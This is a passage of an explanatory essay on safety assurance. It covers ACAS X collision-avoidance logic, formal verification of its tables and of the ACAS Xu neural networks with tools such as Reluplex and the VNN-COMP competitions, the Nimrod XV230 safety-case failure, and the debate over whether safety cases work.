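A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose altitude comes in levels, with the intruder at level 0. If the aircraft is also at level 0 when the time runs out, they collide, and the penalty is 100. Each step with an advisory adds a penalty of 1. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays at its level with probability 1/2 and drifts up or down one level with probability 1/4 each. With a climb advisory, it rises one level with probability 1/2, two levels with probability 1/4 and not at all with probability 1/4. A descend advisory has the same probabilities for moving down.

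With one step left, the costs at level 0 are:

- No advisory: 1/2 × 100 = 50.
- Climb: 1 + 1/4 × 100 = 26.
- Descend: also 26.

The best choice is therefore to climb or descend, at a cost of 26. At level 1, giving no advisory costs 25, but a climb costs only 1 because it cannot lead to level 0. At level 2, the aircraft needs no advisory because, even without one, it cannot reach level 0 in a single step.

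With two steps left, a "climb" advisory at level 0 leads to level 0, 1 or 2, where the lowest costs are 26, 1 and 0. Its expected cost is therefore 1 + 1/4 × 26 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 8, compared with 13.5 for no advisory. Repeating this calculation for the other levels and steps gives the table below. The levels below 0 are the same, with "descend" in place of "climb".

| Level | 4 steps left | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left | Collision time |
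|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None, 0.59 | None, 0.44 | None, 0.25 | None, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Climb, 1.59 | Climb, 1.44 | Climb, 1.25 | Climb, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | None, 2.56 | Climb or descend, 3.69 | Climb or descend, 8 | Climb or descend, 26 | 100 |

With four steps left, an aircraft one level above the intruder should already climb, but an aircraft at the intruder's altitude should wait. This is because it may well drift up or down by itself, and the pilot can then move further in that direction. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same gap in the advisories of a simplified ACAS X. Nobody had written a rule for it, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

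The gap also depends on the penalties. If the penalty for a collision were 1,000 instead of 100, the penalty for an immediate climb or descent from level 0 with four steps left would be 6.27, compared with 9.59 for waiting, so the best action would be to alert at once.

The real calculation involves up to 10 million states. In 2012 it took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. Dynamic programming never lists the possible flight paths, which outnumbered the particles in the universe, because each step needs only the costs from the step after it.

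In flight, the on-board computer reads its sensors once a second and estimates how likely each state is. It looks up the costs for the likely states and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. Since an aircraft is seldom exactly at a grid point, the computer interpolates between neighbouring points.

Dynamic programming is design by search, but unlike evolution, it guarantees that no other table has a lower expected cost under the same model, costs and grid. The engineers therefore don't need to worry that the search stopped too early or got stuck, as happened in some of Thompson's early attempts, but they still need reasons to believe that the model and the costs are right.

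### Simulated results against TCAS II

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the two systems on several sets of encounters. One set replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS advisories. Others came from statistical models of US airspace, models of particular procedures, and deliberately difficult cases that engineers had used to test TCAS.

The evaluation measured safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The evaluation also counted advisories issued during normal procedures that already keep aircraft safely apart.

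| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Advisories when aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Advisories when aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Advisories on approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X lowered the risk ratio by about 46%, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report 40% fewer alerts overall. The designers of TCAS II had to trade protection against false alarms when they chose the 25-second limit. ACAS X improved both, which suggests that the TCAS II rules fell some way short of the best available trade-off.

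The exception was parallel runways, where ACAS X gave over a third more advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace this to the model, which did not include parallel approaches, so dynamic programming could not allow for them.

Some of the improvement may also come from fitting the logic to the test encounters, because a team of experts ran each version through all the sets of encounters, asked for changes, and repeated this for six rounds. Such fitting is probably a smaller problem than it was for Thompson's tone detector, because the experts changed a limited number of settings and the computer optimised the table against a separate model. The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013, with the new logic running on existing TCAS hardware.

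### Where the reasons went

In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues identified certification as a particular concern. If a future system used the optimised logic directly, engineers might not be able to understand that logic by reading it. The safety community would then need confidence in the method that produced it, as well as in the simulations and flight tests that any version of TCAS has to pass.

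For TCAS II, engineers could in principle give a separate reason for each rule, such as the one about waiting when another aircraft may level off 600 feet away. In the ACAS X table, the reason for every entry is that the recommended action had the lowest expected cost, so people have to justify the probabilities, the costs, the grid and the simulated encounters instead of the individual entries.

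This is easier in some ways, because engineers can check a model of pilot response times against radar recordings and correct any mistake in one place. The computer then recalculates the table, and airlines can load it without changing the code. But an error in the model or the costs can affect advice anywhere in the table, and people may not notice it by looking at the entries.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for such effects. They rebuilt an early version of the system from published descriptions and used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from every state instead of sampling encounters. In their model, a pilot who receives a first advisory has a one in six chance each second of starting to follow it.

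The highest chance of a near collision from any starting state was about 7 in 10,000, or about 2 in 100 million if the pilot always responded at once. Much of the safety therefore depends on what pilots do, as it does with TCAS II.

They also found situations in which the system gave no advice although the chance of a near collision was above 10%. Two aircraft in level flight, within 100 feet of each other in altitude and less than about 12 seconds from meeting, were certain to reach such a situation. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute this to the chosen costs. The chance of an encounter developing that far was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

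Another problem arose because the designers had put a cost on changing directly from a climb to a descent, but not on cancelling the climb first. In one encounter, the system told the pilot to climb, cancelled the advisory two seconds later, and told the pilot to descend a second after that. There is no rule to edit, so an engineer would have to prevent this by changing the costs or adding more history to the state.

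### Proving where each advisory is safe

Model checking of this kind relies on much the same model as the optimisation, so a mistake in the model could affect both. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a separate model, based on the equations of motion, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They could not verify the table directly because interpolation divides its five-dimensional space of encounters into 29,212,664 regions, and aircraft move continuously through them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) estimate in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases.

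Jeannin and colleagues therefore set the table aside at first. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it prevents every near collision, and proved that this safe region is correct. They could then check whether the table gave the advisory only inside its safe region. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The aircraft's horizontal velocity relative to each other is constant, so neither of them turns.
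- The intruder's vertical speed is constant.
- The pilot begins to comply within a fixed time, normally five seconds, or three if the system has strengthened an earlier advisory.
- The pilot then accelerates in the required direction at a quarter of g or more, or a third for a strengthened advisory, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. From then on the aircraft keeps to that speed or exceeds it.

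A pilot can comply in infinitely many ways, because climbing harder than necessary is allowed. The proof handles all of them with one bounding trajectory, which is the path of a pilot who does the least that the advisory permits. Suppose that the intruder is flying level, the pilot responds immediately, the aircraft's vertical speed is v₀, the required climb rate is v, and the minimum acceleration is a. The height gained after t seconds on the bounding trajectory is

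h(t) = v₀t + at²/2, for t up to (v − v₀)/a

h(t) = vt − (v − v₀)²/(2a), after that.

Every other compliant path is at least as high as the bounding trajectory at every moment. The advisory is therefore safe if, at each moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below that trajectory.

For example, suppose a level aircraft at the intruder's altitude receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared, it reaches this rate in about three seconds. From then on, it has climbed roughly 25t − 39 feet at t seconds after the start of the manoeuvre, so it is 100 feet above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the two aircraft take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

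Allowing for a slow response makes the guarantee much harder to prove. During the delay, the model lets the pilot accelerate in either direction at up to half of g. The bounding trajectory must therefore start with five seconds of downward acceleration, which leaves the aircraft 200 feet lower and descending at about 80 feet per second. Under the same formulas, the aircraft needs about 45 seconds, including the delay, to get 100 feet above the intruder. The system that von Essen and Giannakopoulou analysed gave advice only in the last 40 seconds before a possible collision. Requiring a proof that covers every permitted behaviour can therefore rule out advice that would nearly always work.

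Jeannin and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. The theorem also covers encounters in which the advisory changes, as long as each new advisory is inside its own safe region when the system issues it. They proved that an encounter at any angle reduces to a head-on one with an adjusted horizontal distance, so they didn't need a full three-dimensional analysis.

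### Conflicts with the real table

Jeannin and colleagues looked up the first advisory in the July 2014 ACAS X table for 4,461,600 head-on states and checked it against the safe regions for an immediate response. The advisory failed the safety condition in 44,306 states, or about 1%. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

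In one of the conflicts, an intruder is 600 feet above the airliner and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the airliner is climbing at 1,980. They are 4,000 feet apart and will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither pilot reacts, the airliner will rise 660 feet and the intruder will descend 500, so the airliner will pass 560 feet above the intruder. The table gives the advisory "Do Not Climb". If the airliner's pilot levels off at a quarter of g, the airliner climbs only about another 68 feet, and the aircraft pass about 30 feet apart.

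Not all of these conflicts are faults. By design, ACAS X may start with a mild advisory, or none, and issue a stronger one later if the danger continues, whereas the comparison considered only the first advisory. The ACAS X team had independently found some of the same problems in simulations and planned to correct them. The comparison also covered only grid points, although Jeannin and colleagues say their method could extend to the continuous regions between those points. The comparison did not prove the table safe, but it showed where a proof supports the table's advice and gave the developers a list of places to inspect.

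The formulas have a practical advantage over a proof about a particular table because they do not depend on how the advice was chosen, just as the checker for a compiler's register allocation does not depend on the allocator. When the developers change the costs and produce a new table, they can compare it with the same safe regions.

Cleaveland and colleagues later removed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently, and prove conditions under which the airliner's pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision. The intruder's pilot may be confused rather than hostile. The proofs still depend on a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is more agile in every respect.

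### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can tell an aircraft to turn, which requires a much larger table. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) describes a table with 120 million states and a score for each of five actions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It took up more than 2 GB, even after engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly. Its size was a concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory.

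Researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores for each action. An ordinary training objective, which penalises errors of the same size equally, worked badly when the best two actions had nearly the same score, because a small error could reverse their order. The researchers therefore gave a larger penalty to errors that made the best action look worse or another action look better. With this objective, the network agreed with the table in 90–94% of the states where the table recommended a turn, compared with 72–74% under the ordinary one.

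The network needed about a thousandth of the table's memory. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it did better than the table on Julian and colleagues' measures of safety and alerting. They attribute this to the network's smoothness, since the table's advice changed abruptly between grid points.

Still, the network lost the main advantage of dynamic programming, which had made the table optimal for its model and grid. The network, also found by search, only approximated the table, and no theorem limited how far its advice could differ from the table's in a particular state. Julian and colleagues acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about neural networks. ACAS Xu had flown successfully on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014, and the researchers expected the version for airliners to become the next international standard.

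### ReLU units and case splitting

Researchers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, each covering one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Together they take up less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used them to test a new method for proving properties of neural networks.

Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU computes a weighted sum x of the values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, x). It is called active when x is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when x is negative and the output is zero.

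For any fixed choice of which units are active, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard procedure, can quickly decide whether such equations have a solution within given limits. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two hidden units. One receives the input x, the other receives −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on:

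y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose somebody wants to prove that y is never more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in that range with y greater than 1. Looking at each unit separately isn't enough, because each can pass on anything from 0 to 1, which would allow y to reach 2. The verifier therefore splits on the first unit:

- If the first unit is active, x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so the second unit passes on 0. The output is x, which is at most 1.
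- If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0. The second unit then passes on −x, so the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every number in the range, including those nobody would have tested. Two units have four combinations of states, but the verifier had to check only two because the first unit's state determined the second's.

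Reluplex is designed to avoid even this much splitting. It temporarily lets a unit's incoming and outgoing values be inconsistent, then repairs them one at a time. Suppose the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. It then raises the first unit's outgoing value to match, then its incoming value, then x. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly passes on 0, so x = 0.5 is an answer, found without splitting. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a unit only after five repairs had failed to resolve its inconsistency. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the resulting limits often left only one possible case for each of the others.

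### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The networks give each advisory a score, and the lowest score is best.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory under similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
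| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 | Both proved for all 42 |
| The network advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, the network advises the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

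They also proved three further properties, each for a single network. One of these proofs took about 50 hours. Verifying a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Still, the proofs were a large step, because earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

For the last property in the table, Reluplex produced an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row involved the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. People later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant the property had been too strict. That decision may be right, but somebody revised the specification after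 seeing the result, so a safety case would need to justify the change.

The ten properties also do not guarantee that the system achieves its main purpose, which is to prevent collisions. A network could satisfy all ten and still give a series of turns that ended in a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested closing this gap by combining their method with that of Jeannin and colleagues. But the safe regions concern climbs and descents, so somebody would first have to prove similar regions for turns.

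### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers of network verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

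The ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller examples. The original properties give 186 problems, and some took days or never finished when researchers first tried them. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It uses graphics processors to calculate limits on each unit's value, and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

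The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Size alone exaggerates the progress in verification, because difficulty also depends on the property being verified. Some problems for that network let only one pixel vary, so most of the calculation stays nearly fixed. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters because their designers kept them small enough to verify.

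Most of the image problems concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image do not change the network's answer. One classifier, trained with proofs of local robustness in mind, classified 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of test images, a verifier could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Across six classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN reached no result within 1,000 seconds on about 5% of 60,000 problems.

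These proofs are narrower than the ones about ACAS Xu. An engineer can state in numbers what "directly ahead" means for an aircraft, but no one has a comparable definition of every picture that contains a pedestrian. Proving robustness around known images doesn't require one, but the proof covers only those images and others close to them.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier's proofs depend on the verifier being correct, and verifiers contain bugs. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been much slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error but did not guarantee that their results were correct.

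Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results, or violations reported without a counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools in 2026. Agate accounted for 955 of these, and its developer blames a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The counts include both false claims and missing counterexamples, so they don't give the rate of false proofs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, so developers had good reason to avoid incorrect results.

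False proofs are particularly hard to detect. A verifier that reports that a property fails must supply an input, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but no single input can confirm that a property holds. The competition therefore includes problems whose answers are known in advance. For one set, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without one, then translated each into a network. Another set has counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them.

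Even checking a counterexample can be difficult near the edge of a property. Previous competitions allowed for rounding by accepting inputs slightly outside the stated limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output is slightly off still earns points, but the organisers no longer treat it as evidence against another tool's proof.

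Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require any verifier that reports that a property holds to supply a proof others can check, as proof-carrying code does for programs. Such a proof might still be a very long list of cases. Some researchers have tried to shorten proofs about small transformers by first working out how each network performs its task.

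## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case written after the system

When Jeannin and colleagues compared the ACAS X table with their safe regions, its developers were still revising it and could act on the conflicts. The Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), had been in service for more than thirty years when work on its safety case began in 2001.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute, the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in the air and all 14 people aboard died.

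The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the accident. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented it.

### Fuel beside a hot duct

The fire started in a bay in the lower fuselage where fuel pipes ran close to a duct carrying very hot air. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, but investigators had photographs and recording equipment from the crash site. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and next most likely from a leaking pipe coupling.

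The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack to the duct system in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s were warnings, as was a burst duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, when the safety case was still unfinished.

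### How the hazard passed

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

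Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed. BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

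Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. This assumption made the safety case seem like only paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if the fleet had gone all that time without a fire of this kind, the flat-prior formula from Littlewood and Strigini would give an observer who knew nothing else a probability of 30/(30 + 5), or about 86%, of another five years without one, and so a one in seven chance of a fire in that time. The calculation also assumes that conditions stayed the same, but the permanent refuelling equipment was only about twelve years old in 2001, the RAF was using its Nimrods more heavily, and their parts were ageing.

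### Arguing for an aircraft that already exists

Hawker Siddeley could have kept the duct away from the fuel in 1969 by changing a drawing, but by 2001 the same correction would have meant modifying aircraft that the RAF needed for operations. A safety case written this late can still lead to changes, as Haddon-Cave's conclusion about the accident implies. But somebody has to ask for those changes, and they cost more than changes made during design and much more than finding a reason to tolerate the hazard.

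This gives the people writing the case a motive to look for support. Haddon-Cave cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who calls a case that avoids uncomfortable facts so that developers need not consider a redesign an "apologetic safety case". The usual layout can encourage this. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw a safety case, the claim that the system is safe goes at the top and the writers fill in the support underneath. Haddon-Cave warns that such a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

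The Nimrod's history also shows why someone who writes a safety case after the system is built may have trouble recovering the original reasons for its design. Two companies made the three design decisions over about twenty years. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft were often "archaeological" searches through decades-old documents, and that they described the original design rather than the aged aircraft. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid therefore advised against reconstructing the safety case that engineers should have written during development. They recommended looking for hazards in the aircraft's current use, and arguing that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe".

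Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in 2017. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them short, and having the armed services write them with help from crews and maintenance staff. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009.

The British military still uses safety cases. Its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, advises authors to claim only that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. It also gives an example of a claim that would be false: that all aircrew are qualified, when training units fly with people who are not yet qualified. It suggests claiming instead that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor.

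### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, who developed the intent specification for TCAS II, thinks the problem goes beyond the Nimrod. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), her main objection to using safety cases to approve systems is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will usually find a way to do so.

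She restated her argument in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might present. She expected safety cases to work less well than detailed rules based on past experience, unless somebody found a way to counter the bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

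Leveson's alternative is to use hazard analysis to generate requirements while engineers can still change the design. According to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), an attendee's notes on one of her talks, she considers it futile to use hazard analysis to prove that a finished system is safe. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she recommends enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves instead of focusing on the reliability of each component. Engineers using her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), look for control actions that would be hazardous and the circumstances that could lead to them.

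Such an analysis of the Nimrod might have started from the hazard of a fire in the bay and derived the constraint that fuel must never reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. In 1969, this constraint would have given the designers a reason to move or shield the duct. In 1979, anyone adding to the duct would have had to check the constraint again. In 1989, analysts of the new refuelling equipment would have asked what happens if fuel keeps flowing after a tank is full. That is a hazardous control action even if every pipe and pump works, so a study of component failures could miss it.

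Leveson's method also comes late, though, for an aircraft already in service. Engineers could have used it in 2001 to work out what to change, but they would still have needed somebody to pay for the change. Someone must also decide when a new design is safe enough to use, and that person will want reasons for believing it is.

### Replies from defenders

Some critics assume that a safety case is always written after the system. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject this premise in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, although they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Offshore oil operators prepare an installation's safety case at the design stage and use its first hazard analysis to modify the design, as Zotov (2021) explains in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, use Leveson's own method, STPA, alongside a safety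 case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. Safety cases therefore need not be written as late as the Nimrod's was.

The most detailed reply comes from Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety-case rules after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and later designed Australia's offshore regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he calls the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and objects to how much weight Leveson gives it. He thinks the remedy for confirmation bias is a well-paid, expert regulator who challenges each case. Nobody filled that role for the Nimrod, because its independent adviser did not read the reports.

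Wilkinson also defends safety cases against detailed rules. Leveson had compared them with the US Navy's programme for nuclear submarines, but the navy runs a few classes of similar vessels, whereas many companies run offshore installations that differ widely. Rules written for one installation may not suit another. Zotov describes a fire-protection regulation that prevented operators from concentrating a limited supply of water where it would have done the most good. Wilkinson argues that rules also have the same logical problem as safety cases, because somebody has to show that following them makes an installation safe.

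Wilkinson's reply is persuasive about the Nimrod, but it gives the regulator much of the responsibility. Leveson had already doubted that regulators could have the expertise to judge every argument. Wilkinson's career also gives him an interest in the success of the rules he defends.

### Assurance 2.0 and a broken step

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a problem, and their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is meant to make it harder for a weak argument to pass. Each step should be deductive as far as possible, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true. Such a step usually needs a side-condition, an extra statement that rules out the exceptions. Whoever writes the case must write down the side-condition, support it like any other claim, and then search for defeaters.

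The bay on the Nimrod gives a small example, simplified and not taken from the real safety case:

- Claim: no fuel reaches the hot duct.
- Subclaim 1: the fuel pipes in the bay do not leak.
- Subclaim 2: the couplings between the pipes do not leak.
- Side-condition: fuel can enter the bay only through a leaking pipe or coupling.

If the last three statements are true, so is the first. Without the side-condition, the two subclaims would only make the claim more plausible, and a reader might not notice what was missing.

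*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a mechanic finding fuel on the duct. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example if engineers tested the couplings with new seals but the seals in service are decades old. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the lower claims to the higher one.

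The undercutting defeater is that a tank can overflow during air-to-air refuelling and the fuel can run into the bay. Both subclaims may still be true, but the side-condition is false, so they no longer establish the claim. More testing of the couplings would not help. The engineers could change the aircraft so that an overflow drains elsewhere, and add a third subclaim with evidence that it does. They could also restrict the claim to flights without air-to-air refuelling, but then the RAF would have to stop refuelling Nimrods in the air or accept that the safety case did not cover flights with refuelling.

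Assurance 2.0 also uses counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Someone would try to show that fuel will reach the duct, perhaps by tracing a path from the refuelling equipment to the bay. That person would be looking for reasons to think the aircraft is dangerous, so confirmation bias would help uncover the hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want authors to record every defeater and how they resolved it, which saves repeated work and helps reviewers. They recognise that some doubts will remain, and they attach probabilities only to a case whose reasoning is already sound. Under these rules, an open hazard such as H73 would have counted as an unresolved defeater, and nobody could have hidden it behind high overall confidence.

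The method has two limits. Writing "fuel can enter the bay only through a leaking pipe or coupling" prompts a reader to look for exceptions, but the reader has to know that tanks can overflow to find this one. The crews and mechanics at Kinloss were probably better placed to know this than the office staff who wrote the case. Somebody also has to read the result. H73 was already on the Nimrod's list of hazards, marked as open, and it passed through two organisations that were supposed to check it.

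### Evidence that safety cases work

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases make systems safer. Sujan (2016), in a review of several industries, also notes the criticism that evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. Most of the existing evidence concerns people's opinions or changes over time. None of the studies described here compares similar projects with and without a safety case.

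| Evidence | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra Group, 2003, quoted by Wilkinson | Review of literature on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of Britain's safety-case rules | Good support for better identification and control of hazards, mixed views on safety culture, disputes over cost | Perceptions, not accident rates |
| Zotov, 2021 | North Sea oil before and after the rules | Major accidents that used to recur have ceased | No comparison group |
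| The Nimrod Review, 2009 | Investigation of one accident | A bad safety case missed a fatal hazard | A single case, chosen because it failed |

Leveson wrote that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the official figures he points to begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they cannot show what the rules changed.

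Zotov's before-and-after comparison would have a problem even with perfect records, because a long gap between accidents can occur by chance. At an invented average rate of one major accident every ten years, the chance of twenty years without one would be e⁻², or about 14%, even if nothing had improved. If accidents really did become rarer, the cause would still be uncertain. Drew Rae (2014), summing up the mailing-list discussion, pointed out that safety cases are often introduced as part of sweeping reforms, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Governments also tend to introduce such reforms after a disaster, when the next few years would probably look better anyway.

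Minor accidents are more common, but Wilkinson warns against using them as a substitute, because a company's rate of ordinary workplace injuries is a poor guide to its risk of a fire or explosion.

Habli and colleagues complain that researchers have worked hard on how to structure, review and even automatically generate safety cases, but have hardly tested the claims made for them. They add that other safety activities face the same questions, so the missing evidence is not by itself a reason to prefer a different method. Researchers could test part of the claim without waiting for accidents. They could plant known hazards in a design, give it to several teams, ask only some of them to write a safety case, and count how many of the hazards each team found and how many of those it called tolerable.

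## Learned perception in cars: process evidence, guards and mileage

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, but a car's camera supplies hundreds of thousands per image. A definition of "pedestrian" in those numbers would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a parked van, but exclude a photograph of a person on the side of a bus. Nobody can write such a definition, so developers train a network on labelled pictures instead. Because the pictures are only examples, they don't give developers a complete specification to prove the network against.

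A safety case for such a network has to use other evidence, such as how its developers trained and tested it, how simpler components can override it, and how it has performed on the road.

### SMIRK and the AMLAS method

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first complete and fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

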